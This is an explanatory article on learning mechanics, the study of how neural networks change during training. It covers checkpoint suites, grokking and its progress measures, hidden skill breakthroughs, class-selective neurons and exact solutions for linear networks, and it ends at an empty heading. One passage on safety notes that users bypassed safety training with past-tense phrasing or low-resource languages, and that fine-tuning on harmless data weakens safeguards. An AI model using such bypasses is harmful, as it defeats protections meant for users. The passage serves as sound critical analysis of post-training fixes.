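# Learning mechanics: studying how neural networks train through the signals inside them

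## What is learning mechanics, and what can be measured while a network trains?

Learning mechanics is the study of how a neural network changes while it trains. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training automatically adjusts these weights in many small steps until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers mostly judge a network by its final performance, but learning mechanics covers how the weights and the activity they produce inside the network change along the way. The practice is older than the name, which dates from the mid-2020s.

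### How a network trains

Rhee, in *The Learning Mechanics Introduction to Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, starts from the standard example of recognising handwritten digits. The input x is a list of pixel intensities and the output is ten numbers, one for each digit. In between sit several layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers coming into it by a table of weights (a matrix W) and then applies a simple nonlinear function σ to every result. A common choice of σ, called ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. A network with L layers therefore computes

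f(x) = W_L σ(W_{L−1} σ(… σ(W_1 x))).

The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. A number called the loss measures how wrong they are, for instance by adding up the squared differences between the outputs and the right answers. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. Write θ(t) for the list of all weights after t steps, and L(θ) for the loss those weights give. The gradient ∇L is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight, and each slope tells how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up a little. Every step moves the weights the other way:

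θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)).

The small positive number η is the learning rate, which scales the step.

The smallest possible case is a network with one weight w and output wx, trained on a single example with input 2 and right answer 6. The loss is (6 − 2w)² and its slope is −4(6 − 2w). At w = 1, the output is 2, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. With a learning rate of η = 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8, so the output rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. A second step gives w = 2.28 and a loss of about 2.07, and further steps bring the weight closer to 3, where the loss is zero. With η = 0.3, the first step would have moved w from 1 to 5.8, past 3, and raised the loss to 31.36.

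Computing the loss over the whole training set at every step would take far too long, so developers compute the gradient on a fresh batch of examples each time, which makes the path of the weights noisier. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and one batch can hold a couple of million tokens. Most developers also use an optimiser, such as Adam, that updates the weights using running averages of past gradients.

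A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Comparing two runs that differ only in their seed shows how much a result depends on those choices.

### Four kinds of internal signal

Loss and accuracy (the share of correct answers on a test) depend only on the network's outputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long work on deep learning theory, calls them external metrics and recommends recording internal metrics as well. Internal signals fall into four families.

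The weights are the most direct signal. Their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, measures their overall size in a single number. Gradients show which way the weights are about to move and how strongly, and how the gradient changes as the weights change gives the curvature of the loss. Representations are the activations, the numbers that a layer passes on for a given input. Comparing them across inputs shows which inputs the network represents similarly at that point in training. Attention patterns exist only in networks with attention, chiefly transformers, which most current language models use. For each position in a text, a component called an attention head assigns shares to that position and the earlier ones, and these shares show where the head draws information from.

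Loss can fall during training in two networks that work differently inside. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, trained a network to compress each sentence into a code and then rebuild the sentence word by word from the code and the preceding words. The rebuilding loss fell under every setting they plotted. Under a light penalty on the code, the code carried about 5.5 nats of information about the sentence (a nat is roughly 1.4 bits). Under a heavy penalty, it carried 0.33 nats, and swapping in the code of a different sentence barely changed the predicted words, so the network was predicting each word almost entirely from the words before it. Because the loss fell in both cases, it took a measurement of the code to tell them apart.

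### The name and its two senses

The name comes from *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a paper dated 24 April 2026 and revised that November. In it, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of training is taking shape and should be called "learning mechanics". Most of the fourteen authors had just finished their PhDs. On a podcast by Imbue, the AI company where Jamie Simon is a research fellow, Daniel Kunin recalled that the paper grew out of a week's retreat in the Berkshires. The phrase may be slightly older, since *A Quickstart Guide to Learning Mechanics*, an unsigned online guide, summarizes deep learning theory "as of 2025".

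Kunin explained the analogy with physics on the same podcast. Learning changes parameters, so a model that learns is moving through the space of possible parameters, and physicists have spent centuries working out how to describe movement. The weights correspond to a position, the loss to a landscape of hills and valleys, and the update rule to a law of motion. (The fit is loose. In Newton's mechanics a force changes a body's velocity, while in plain gradient descent the gradient sets the displacement directly, so the better picture is a ball sinking through treacle.)

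The one-weight network above shows what solving such a motion means. At η = 0.05 its error, 6 − 2w, shrinks by a factor of 0.6 at every step. The error after t steps is therefore 4 × 0.6^t, which can be calculated without running the training. Rhee derives a similar formula for linear regression with any number of weights, but nobody has one for the deep networks in everyday use.

Training is hard to explain because it is complex, even though all of it can be observed. Simon and Kunin's group remark that nothing about the learning process is hidden. As Rhee explains, every weight, activation and gradient can be known exactly at every step, and an experimenter can stop training, change one weight and observe the effect. The governing equation is also known in advance, because it is the update rule, whereas a biologist studying a cell has to infer the equations from partial and noisy observations.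 But the update to any one weight depends on the current values of many others, so a change in layer 3 alters the gradients in layer 17. The function σ also prevents exact solutions in nearly all cases. Finally, whatever a network learns comes from its data, and nobody has characterised the structure of natural images or language well.

In the strict sense, learning mechanics is a mathematical theory. Simon and colleagues want it to describe training dynamics through coarse aggregate statistics and to make quantitative predictions that experiments could prove false. They call it the physics of deep learning and compare mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the features and circuits a trained network uses to compute, to biology. Researchers disagree about whether such a theory is possible.

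In its wider sense, learning mechanics covers any study of training through internal signals, whether or not it produces an equation, and most measurements so far belong here. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe models as snapshots of processes that evolve over time. They want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour, as well as the usual question of why it gave a particular output. *Interpreting Across Time*, a project of the non-profit research group EleutherAI, starts from the same view and also aims to find out how people who train models can induce or suppress a behaviour. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) separates two aims within this work. Some researchers want to explain how mechanisms form, stabilise or disappear. Others use the differences between checkpoints as a tool, for example to decide between two explanations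 of what a finished model does. Much of this work goes by other names, such as "training dynamics".

### Logging a run or saving it

Quantities that can be known in principle still have to be recorded, which takes storage. Logging signals during training can keep the amount small. The weights and gradients are already in memory, so the training program can compute their norms and save one number per norm at each logged step. For one small image classifier, Karlov and Kravatskiy needed 39 KiB to store such a log and 559 MiB to store the sequence of weight vectors, over 14,000 times as much.

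However, a live log contains only what someone thought to record in advance. Some signals are also slow to compute. In the sentence-compressing network, checking the loss once on a fixed set of sentences took 7 milliseconds, while checking once how much information the code carried and whether the network still used it took 209 milliseconds.

With a checkpoint, by contrast, anyone can use the saved weights to compute a representation, an attention pattern or a statistic invented after the run, but only for the moment saved. Anything that appeared and disappeared between two checkpoints is lost. Storage also grows with the size of the network. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a model with 6.9 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes, and 154 copies take up about 2.1 terabytes. Resuming a run exactly where it stood requires more than the weights. It requires a full training state, which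 in *SwaFlow* (Oba, Mizuki and colleagues, 2026) includes the state of the optimiser and the position in the training data.

Analysing checkpoints also takes computing time, since each one is an entire model that has to be loaded and run. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), a study of which training texts a model memorises, had 154 checkpoints available per model but used seven in most of its experiments because of the computation required. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used 20 checkpoints for one measurement and five for another, from a run of more than 1.4 million steps. Saved checkpoints often give a coarse view of training, even when developers have published many of them.

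### The public checkpoint suites

Few researchers can afford to train a large model just to study how it trains. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) put the cost of their 32-billion-weight model at about $2.75 million, for 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Researchers outside the companies that build large models therefore rely on a few public suites, which are families of models released with their intermediate checkpoints.

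An early one is *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a set of 25 reproductions of the language model BERT that differ only in their seeds. The release includes 28 checkpoints for each of five runs. The seeds matter as much as the checkpoints, because a pattern in a single run may be due to its particular starting weights. Biderman, Khan and colleagues warn that even high-level findings can depend on the seed.

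*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents a suite of language models designed for studying how such models change during training. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, with each size trained once on a public text collection and once on a deduplicated version of it. Each of the 16 models has 154 checkpoints: the untrained network, steps that double from 1 to 512, and every thousandth step up to 143,000. Within each version of the collection, models of all sizes saw the same text in the same order, so a difference between them at a given step cannot come from the data. Among the other suites the paper compares, GPT-Neo came closest with 30 checkpoints per model, while OPT had two and GPT-2 had one.

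In one of the team's own case studies, the spaced checkpoints showed when a change happened during training, which the finished models alone could not have shown. After about step 65,000, roughly 45% of the way through training, models with 2.8 billion weights or more began to show a link between their accuracy on a question and how often its terms occurred in the training text. This link was absent at earlier checkpoints and largely absent in smaller models throughout training.

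Pythia's weakness was that each model was trained with only one seed. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, are larger and similarly open. For Olmo 3, the developers released every intermediate checkpoint of the models with 7 and 32 billion weights, along with the training data, code and logs. Outside researchers had already used earlier OLMo models. The experiments in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) use released checkpoints of two of them and of Amber, from the LLM360 project, taken at different points in training runs of up to 3.9 trillion tokens.

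Marin, which began at Stanford in 2024 and now comes mainly from the non-profit Open Athena, also makes its research process public. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), Marin's developers share discussions, data sources and the results of failed experiments, among other things.

SwaFlow, from November 2026, is the newest of these suites. It contains 386 full training states, mostly from models that generate text by recovering tokens from noise, with conventional next-token models trained on the same data for comparison. Oba and colleagues held the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so that the checkpoints of a run differ only in the data the model has seen. Many developers lower the rate during training, so a change between two of their checkpoints may come from the data, the smaller steps, or both.

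Most developers release much less. "Open-weight" models such as Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 come as final checkpoints, without the training data or intermediate checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues note that the 32-billion-weight Qwen 3 was released without even its base model, the version before the final rounds of training. Companies that only sell access to their models do not publish the weights. Even SwaFlow's developers saved a checkpoint only every 20 billion tokens and, for most of each run, released only every second one. Independent researchers can therefore follow models with up to some tens of billions of weights from start to finish, but only the companies that train the largest commercial models have those models' training history.

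## Why study training when final accuracy is known?

Anyone with a test set can measure a finished model's accuracy, but following its training takes checkpoints, storage and computing time. Biderman and colleagues argue that a science of AI needs this extra work. They object to a habit they call "fix it in post", a film industry phrase for leaving problems from the set for editors to correct. When a trained model produces unwanted outputs, developers usually train it a little more on corrective examples or filter its inputs and outputs. For example, the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly images of white men when users asked for a CEO. OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests, which made the images more varied but left the model's bias in place.

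### The argument and its three tests

Researchers can trace which parts of a finished model produce a given answer, but the final weights don't show how those parts formed or in what order. Trott makes a similar case from cognitive science in *How a model got its weights*. Developmental psychologists follow infants through the milestones of language learning because the sequence helps to show how children acquire and reorganise their knowledge. For example, if ability A always comes before ability B, B cannot be the source of A, which tests on adults would not reveal.

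The next premise is that an account of the training process applies to every model the process produces, whereas a description of one network's circuits applies only to one set of weights. Tigges and co-authors (2024), cited by Biderman and colleagues, followed circuits across checkpoints and model sizes and found that the overall mechanism stayed the same while the neurons taking part in it kept changing. A statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" may therefore be true of only one model at one moment in training.

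Trott describes a regularity that does carry over to some extent. Fehlauer and co-authors (2025) compared the predictions of PolyPythias models that differed only in their seeds. Early in training the predictions rapidly became more alike, then they diverged, and later they slowly converged again, though less so in smaller models. This pattern comes from the training procedure rather than from any single network. Still, all of these models share a design and a body of training text, so the result does not show that the pattern would hold if either changed. Biderman and colleagues concede that even high-level mechanisms sometimes differ between runs, so researchers have to check case by case how far an explanation carries over.

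The last premise is that developers can change training while it is running. If they saw a model beginning to memorise private text, they could alter the data before the model had firmly memorised it. This works only if some signal reveals the problem early enough and the developers know what to change.

Biderman and colleagues use these premises to derive three tests of understanding, each harder than the one before. Prediction means forecasting a property of a model from its training set-up, before the run ends and ideally before it starts. Intervention means noticing that a run is heading toward a bad result and redirecting it. Design means choosing the properties and then building a training procedure that reliably produces them.

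Scaling laws, which are curves fitted to earlier runs, predict a model's final loss from its size and computing budget with reasonable accuracy. Researchers are much less able to design a model that behaves in a specified way. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession at the rate recorded in US labour statistics. Biderman and colleagues note that matching the training images to those rates does not produce that result, and that no current training method does.

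They call these abilities signs of progress towards a theory, not the theory itself, because someone could have all three without understanding anything. A curve fitted to past runs can predict a property without identifying its cause, and a search through enough training recipes can find one that works for unknown reasons. Scaling laws, their main success story, are open to this complaint. They also want an explanation of why training produces the behaviour. They judge explanations by criteria borrowed from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. One is fruitfulness, which means that a good theory leads to phenomena nobody had noticed. Research on a puzzle called grokking comes closest to meeting this criterion.

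### Grokking: what happened while test accuracy stood still

In grokking, which Power and co-authors reported in 2022, a network gets every training example right but keeps failing on new examples for a long time, then quite suddenly gets those right too. Before that jump, accuracy doesn't show that anything is changing inside the network, so grokking is a good test of whether internal signals provide information that accuracy doesn't.

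*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a small transformer that had learned modular addition. The task is to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150, so the answer is 37. Of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, the network trained on 30%, about 3,830, and was tested on the remaining 8,940 or so. Training ran for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training examples) with strong weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The network soon reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%.

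The finished network turned out to add by rotation. It places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, where the whole number k is a frequency: as a runs from 0 to 112, the point goes round the circle k times. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and a full turn drops out by itself, just as multiples of 113 drop out of a remainder. Each possible answer c receives a score proportional to

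cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With one frequency the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998, uncomfortably close. This network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer reaches the maximum on all of them, so adding the five scores together makes it stand out. Nanda and colleagues checked the account by deleting frequencies from the network's output. Deleting any one of the five raised the loss considerably. Deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

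They then turned these deletions into two measurements they could repeat at every stage of training. Both use a Fourier transform to rewrite the network's scores for all 12,769 pairs as a sum of waves. The restricted loss measures how well the network would do with the rotation method alone. To compute it, they keep only a constant and the waves that express a + b at the five key frequencies. The excluded loss measures how well the network would do without that method, and they compute it on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five should hardly affect a network that relies on memory.

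| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The middle row matters most because it shows that the network kept learning for 8,000 epochs while both ordinary losses stayed flat. The excluded loss was rising, which means that the network depended more and more on the rotation method, even for pairs it had already memorised. The sum of the squared weights was also falling. Rotation needs smaller weights than memorisation, so weight decay favoured it. Test accuracy jumped only during cleanup, when the rotation method was already in place and weight decay was removing the memorised answers.

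Restricted and excluded loss are progress measures, internal quantities that change steadily while a capability forms, even before accuracy moves. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the term to 2022 work by Barak and co-authors on a different toy problem. The two measures explain this network's grokking convincingly, but the evidence is retrospective, because Nanda and colleagues identified the five key frequencies in the trained network and then applied them to earlier stages of the run. Someone watching at epoch 5,000 would have had to work out which frequencies mattered before computing the restricted loss. The measures also fit only this kind of task, and finding them took a lot of manual work. Nanda and colleagues say they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

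### What later work has found about grokking

Nanda's group had shown how one network changed methods. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a reason for the change and drew predictions from it. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. Memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because each added example must be stored separately, while the efficiency of a general rule stays the same. The two should be equally efficient at some critical number of examples, and above that number weight decay should favour the rule. Grokking also requires the network to learn the rule more slowly than it memorises, since otherwise it would generalise without a delay.

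To test the claim about efficiency, the researchers trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on so much data that nearly all of their output came from the rotation method. For a given score, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the training set grew, while the others did not.

The theory also implied that a network that has grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on few enough examples. As far as Varma and colleagues knew, nobody had reported this. They trained networks on all the pairs until accuracy was perfect, then continued on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, and the threshold did not depend on how strong the weight decay was. They named the effect ungrokking. It differs from ordinary forgetting, where new material displaces old, because the networks saw no new examples.

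The theory also allowed a network trained near the critical size to end up half-way, with both methods active, but did not require it. Of 200 runs near that size, at least six ended with middling test accuracy.

The prediction of ungrokking came before the experiment, so this is prospective evidence, and it is the best support that grokking offers for Biderman and colleagues' argument. A full description of the finished network would not have revealed that further training on examples it already got right could make it lose its ability to generalise. The theory is incomplete because it depends on weight decay, and other researchers have seen grokking without any, though it is slower and harder to produce. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, but more weakly.

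Researchers have since made progress on the question of timing that Nanda and colleagues left open. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines the grokking delay as the time a network takes to reach a given accuracy on test examples divided by the time it takes on training examples. In the main run of *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026), the network fitted its training pairs after about 400 steps and passed 90% on the test pairs after about 10,500, a delay of roughly 26. Across different settings, the waiting time was inversely proportional to the learning rate and to the strength of weight decay, so halving either roughly doubled the wait. Researchers can use such a rule to forecast the wait before training starts, which is the demanding form of the prediction test. But each setting had a single seed, all runs used one network design, and the fit leaves out runs that had not reached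 90% when training stopped.

Researchers also know more about when grokking occurs. Some suspected that the transformer architecture was responsible, because the first examples came from transformers, until others found grokking in simpler networks. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), all 20 runs on modular multiplication grokked, and the delay grew in step with the logarithm of the ratio of the weight norm during memorisation to the norm afterwards. The paper also tested sparse parity, where the network must determine whether three particular positions in a string of bits contain an odd number of ones. None of those 15 runs showed a delay, as the paper's theory implied, because memorising did not need larger weights than learning the rule. However, Varma and colleagues cite a 2023 study that did observe grokking on sparse parity, so whether a delay appears must depend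 on the network and its settings as well as the task. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, the delay vanished when the network had enough training data.

Other groups have looked for signals that can be measured without first decoding the network. In *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026), a network was trained to add numbers modulo 37, and a quantity describing the geometry of its output scores began to rise before its accuracy on held-out pairs did. *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026) reports a less consistent signal, a measure of how pronounced the loops are in the shape that 300 test points form inside the network. This measure fell across grokking in ten of twelve runs and rose in the other two. The experiment compared averages from before and after grokking, so it cannot show whether the loops or the accuracy changed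 first. Both signals come from modular arithmetic, and nobody knows yet whether either would be useful in a large language model.

### Skills hidden in the average loss

Modular addition is a single skill, but a language model learns thousands, and its loss curve averages over all of them. Trott points out that this average does not show whether a model learns parts of speech, grammar and word meanings simultaneously or in stages. Finding out requires splitting the loss into components.

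One way to study training is to compare the model with simpler predictors. Trott describes a 2024 study in which Tyler Chang and co-authors compared small language models with n-gram models, which predict each word by counting what has followed the previous few words in a body of text. The networks' predictions most resembled plain word frequencies at around step 1,000. After that they came closest to counts of two-word sequences, then three, four and five, stages that the loss curve alone would not show.

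Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, went further and looked for skills without naming them in advance. They split the loss in two ways. They followed it separately for each predicted token, and they divided each change in it among different directions of movement in the space of weights. Write L(x; θ) for the loss on a single example x when the weights are θ. Between two saved steps, the change is approximately

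L(x; θ(t+1)) − L(x; θ(t)) ≈ Σ_b (slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance moved along b),

where the sum runs over a chosen set of directions b. (The full method adds a correction for curvature.) For the directions, they took those in which the loss surface curved most sharply at successive points in training. They then grouped tokens whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction, on the assumption that such tokens need the same skill.

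The clearest result comes from a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. The experimenters knew to look for two kinds of skill, computing each digit of the answer and sometimes carrying a 1 from the column to the right. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions fairly well but missed carrying, since only 51% of the tokens in even the best group involved a carry. Grouping them by the loss divided by direction raised that figure to 97%. About 36% of the direction-based groups had their breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did.

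Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and every curve has such a point, however gentle it is. The 36% figure therefore shows that learning continued on the plateau along particular directions, but not how abrupt that learning was. The curves they plot for some groups do change suddenly.

They also trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia. For 22 of the 26 directions they kept, at least one group of tokens had a simple grammatical description, such as words following a comma, although the researchers settled the final labels by hand. Along one direction, the loss on one group fell as the loss on another rose. One group consisted of noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and the other of similar-looking phrases that do not, such as items in a list. Averaging the loss over both groups would largely cancel out these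 changes.

Both models are much smaller than commercial ones. The method needs frequent checkpoints and compute-heavy curvature calculations, and Kangaslahti and colleagues name both as obstacles to using it on larger models.

### Neurons left over from early training

Carrying was a skill that the loss curve concealed. Image classifiers present the opposite difficulty, a feature that is easy to see in the finished network and easy to misread. Some of their neurons respond mostly to one class of picture, and researchers long used such neurons to explain what a network was doing. The usual measure of this selectivity compares a neuron's average activation for its favourite class, μ_max, with its average for all the others, μ_rest:

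selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

A neuron that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. One that responds only to dogs scores 1.

Earlier experimenters had tested these neurons by switching them off in trained networks, with conflicting results. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) explain in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* that this method is weak because removing one neuron changes little if others do the same job, and because it cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons at all. They instead added a selectivity term to the loss, which let them turn selectivity up or down during training. They tested this on two image datasets. Turning selectivity down raised test accuracy by over 2% in ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet. In ResNet20 trained on CIFAR10, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and cutting it nearly to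 zero lowered accuracy by about 2%. Turning it up made every network worse. Biderman and colleagues summarise these results as showing that selective neurons damage performance, which is true of the first network but too strong for the second, where they were merely unnecessary.

In an article on the work, Meta AI (2020) asked why networks learn selectivity if they can do well without it. Studying more finished networks was unlikely to answer that. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed a larger classifier, ResNet-50, through 90 epochs of training on ImageNet pictures. Selectivity rose sharply in all layers during the first epoch. In the early and middle layers, it fell over the next few epochs and settled at a lower level, but it stayed high in the last block of layers, just before the output.

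They then suppressed selectivity in the early and middle layers, starting at different times. Strong suppression from the beginning made accuracy clearly worse throughout training, but when the same suppression started at epoch 1 or later, up to epoch 5, the network did about as well as an untouched one. They conclude that the selective neurons in the early and middle layers of a trained network are mostly left over from a brief period when they were useful.

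The experiment shows that timing matters, but it is weaker evidence about the role of selectivity. A strong extra penalty in the first epoch might disturb training in other ways, and when the penalty was weak, its starting time made little difference. Ranadive and colleagues also do not know why early selectivity helps. They found that the representations in early and late layers are unusually similar at that stage, and they suggest that the late layers may reuse rough class distinctions from the early ones, but nobody has tested this directly.

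### Is engineering enough, and can safety wait?

AI has advanced very well without this research, which is one objection to doing it. Developers run large experiments, keep what improves the benchmarks and repair what goes wrong. Biderman and colleagues accept that this works, but argue that improvements found by trial and error are fragile, because without a predictive theory developers cannot anticipate failures, and success at one scale is a poor guide to the next.

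They give the example of aviation, where the Wright brothers measured lift and drag in a wind tunnel and a full theory of flight later turned an experimental art into predictable engineering. But the Wrights flew without that theory, so the example also supports the objection. The cases in this section don't settle the matter either, because none of them improved a model that people use. The 2% gain on Tiny ImageNet is a practical result, but it came from a setting that Leavitt and Morcos held fixed for the whole run, before anyone had followed selectivity through training. To answer the objection fully, researchers would need to show, in a model large enough to matter, an improvement or an avoided failure that trial and error would have missed.

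A newer version of the objection is that AI systems can take over the research, so people don't need to understand the results as long as the models get better. Biderman and colleagues answer that the systems would then improve faster while their failures remained as poorly understood as before. That may not bother someone who cares only about performance, but it matters more to anyone who has to vouch for a model's behaviour in a situation nobody has tested.

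The objection from safety is more urgent. Companies are releasing models now, and measures applied after training can reduce harm immediately, whereas a science of training may take many years. Biderman and colleagues agree that such measures are often necessary and propose to supplement them, not replace them. They also list evidence that these measures fail easily. Users have bypassed safety training by putting a forbidden question in the past tense or in a language with little training data, and further training on harmless examples can weaken the model's safeguards.

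This is good evidence that repairs after training are weak, but testing whether changes made during training would be stronger requires separate experiments. One method to test is gradient routing, introduced in 2024, which controls which weights particular training examples can change so that a capability develops in a known part of the network. A company can add a filter to a model already in use, while a lesson about training mostly benefits the next model. The two approaches compete for money and researchers, but a developer can pursue both.

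### What post-hoc analysis does better

Post-hoc analysis, the study of a model after training has ended, has several advantages that people who argue for studying training tend to overlook. The first step in explaining grokking was post-hoc. Nanda and colleagues had to decode the trained network before they knew what to measure at earlier stages, and without the five frequencies they could not have plotted restricted loss. Varma and colleagues relied on the same decoded method to identify networks that had learned the rule. Both groups could interpret the training history only because someone already understood the trained network.

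Studying the finished model also requires only one set of weights, which is all outsiders have for the many models released without intermediate checkpoints. It is also the model people are using. A company that must explain to a regulator or a customer why its model gave a certain answer needs to know what that model computes today, as does anyone who wants to repair or supervise it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* discusses several ways to repair or supervise a trained model, including editing its stored information, steering its behaviour and monitoring its internal activity.

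Finally, a model's training history can be a poor guide to how the finished model works. The selective neurons in the early and middle layers of ResNet-50 seem to have mattered most in the first epoch. But in the finished network, switching off random neurons in those layers does more damage than switching off the most selective ones.

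## What do the weights show as they change?

Training changes a network by changing its weights, so every other internal signal derives from them. Even a small network has tens of thousands of weights, too many to read if each is plotted. Researchers therefore reduce them to a few statistics, each of which leaves something out.

### Norm, distance and singular values

In the grokking experiments, the weight norm fell as networks moved from memorised answers to a general rule, but the size of the weights is a poor guide to what a network computes. For example, doubling every weight into a hidden ReLU neuron and halving every weight out of it usually changes the norm but leaves the network's output the same for every input.

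The distance ‖θ(t) − θ(0)‖ measures how far the weights are from their starting point. It has the same weakness, because doubling and halving also moves the weights a long way without changing the network's output. It also doesn't depend on the path the weights took, so it is small for a run whose weights moved far away and then came back.

Singular values give more detail than the norm. A matrix stretches some input directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretch factors along a particular set of perpendicular directions, called singular vectors. The squares of the singular values add up to the square of the norm, so a matrix with singular values 5 and 0 has the same norm, 5, as one with singular values 4 and 3, even though the first flattens a plane onto a line and the second keeps both dimensions. The full list of singular values, called the spectrum, therefore shows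 whether a matrix relies on a few directions or many. It does not show which directions they are, because rotating a matrix changes which inputs it responds to but leaves its spectrum the same.

### A network whose training can be solved

Singular values give a complete account of learning in one idealised network. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies a network with two weight matrices and no nonlinear function σ between them, so its output is W₂W₁x. Because the product W₂W₁ is itself a single matrix, the second layer adds nothing to what the network can represent, but it changes how the network learns.

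The data affect training through a table of correlations between inputs and outputs. The singular vectors of this table pair a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs. Each pair is called a mode, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two patterns go together. Under assumptions discussed below, the network learns each mode separately, with one weight w₁ in the first layer and one weight w₂ in the second. The product a = w₁w₂ measures how strongly the network has learned the mode, and training should bring it to s. The mode contributes ½(s − w₁w₂)² to the loss.

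With very small steps, gradient descent becomes a smooth motion known as gradient flow. Measure time in units of 1/η steps, so that t = 1 means 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. The two weights then obey

dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂) and dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂).

The product rule gives the motion of the strength:

da/dt = w₁(dw₂/dt) + w₂(dw₁/dt) = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a).

If the layers start out balanced, with w₁ = w₂, they stay balanced, and each square equals a. That leaves

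da/dt = 2a(s − a),

which has the solution

a(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a(0)).

This curve has the shape of an S. At first a is tiny, and it grows slowly because the gradient for each layer contains the other layer's weight as a factor. As a grows, both gradients grow with it and learning speeds up, until the remaining error s − a becomes small and learning slows again. Setting a = s/2 gives the half-way time,

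t = ln(s/a(0) − 1) / (2s).

If a(0) = 0.001, a strong mode with s = 4 reaches half its final value at t = ln(3999)/8 ≈ 1.04, while a weak mode with s = 1 takes until t = ln(999)/2 ≈ 3.45. A network learning both modes would go through the following stages.

| Time t | Strong mode (s = 4), share of target | Weak mode (s = 1), share of target | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 8.5 |
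| 0.5 | 1% | 0.3% | 8.3 |
| 1 | 43% | 0.7% | 3.1 |
| 1.5 | 98% | 2% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 100% | 5% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 0.001 |

Between t = 1.5 and t = 2 the loss hardly changes, although the weak mode more than doubles in strength. The staged learning comes from the second layer. With a single layer the equation would be da/dt = s − a, and both modes would reach half their final strength at the same time, t ≈ 0.69, without any plateau. More layers make the plateaus longer. With three weight matrices, Saxe and colleagues' general formula becomes da/dt = 3a^(4/3)(s − a), and the weak mode reaches half its final strength only at about t = 9.1.

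The solution assumes that the network is linear, that the steps are infinitely small, and that the inputs are whitened, meaning that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. It also assumes that the layers are balanced and that each mode starts with its own direction in the hidden layer, so that modes do not compete for the same neurons. Saxe and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in simulations. Linear networks that started from small random weights, where the modes do compete, followed the predicted curves fairly closely. A network with the nonlinear function tanh did too, on a task with 32 input patterns whose output features followed a branching tree.

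Small weights keep tanh's inputs near zero, where the function is almost a straight line, which makes that agreement less surprising. Saxe and colleagues expected the formulas to lose accuracy once such a network became properly nonlinear, and thought the good match was probably particular to this task. Real images and texts are also far from whitened. The order of learning seems to carry over, but the half-way times do not. Simon and colleagues point to several studies in which nonlinear networks learned simpler functions before more complex ones.

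### Spectra in language models

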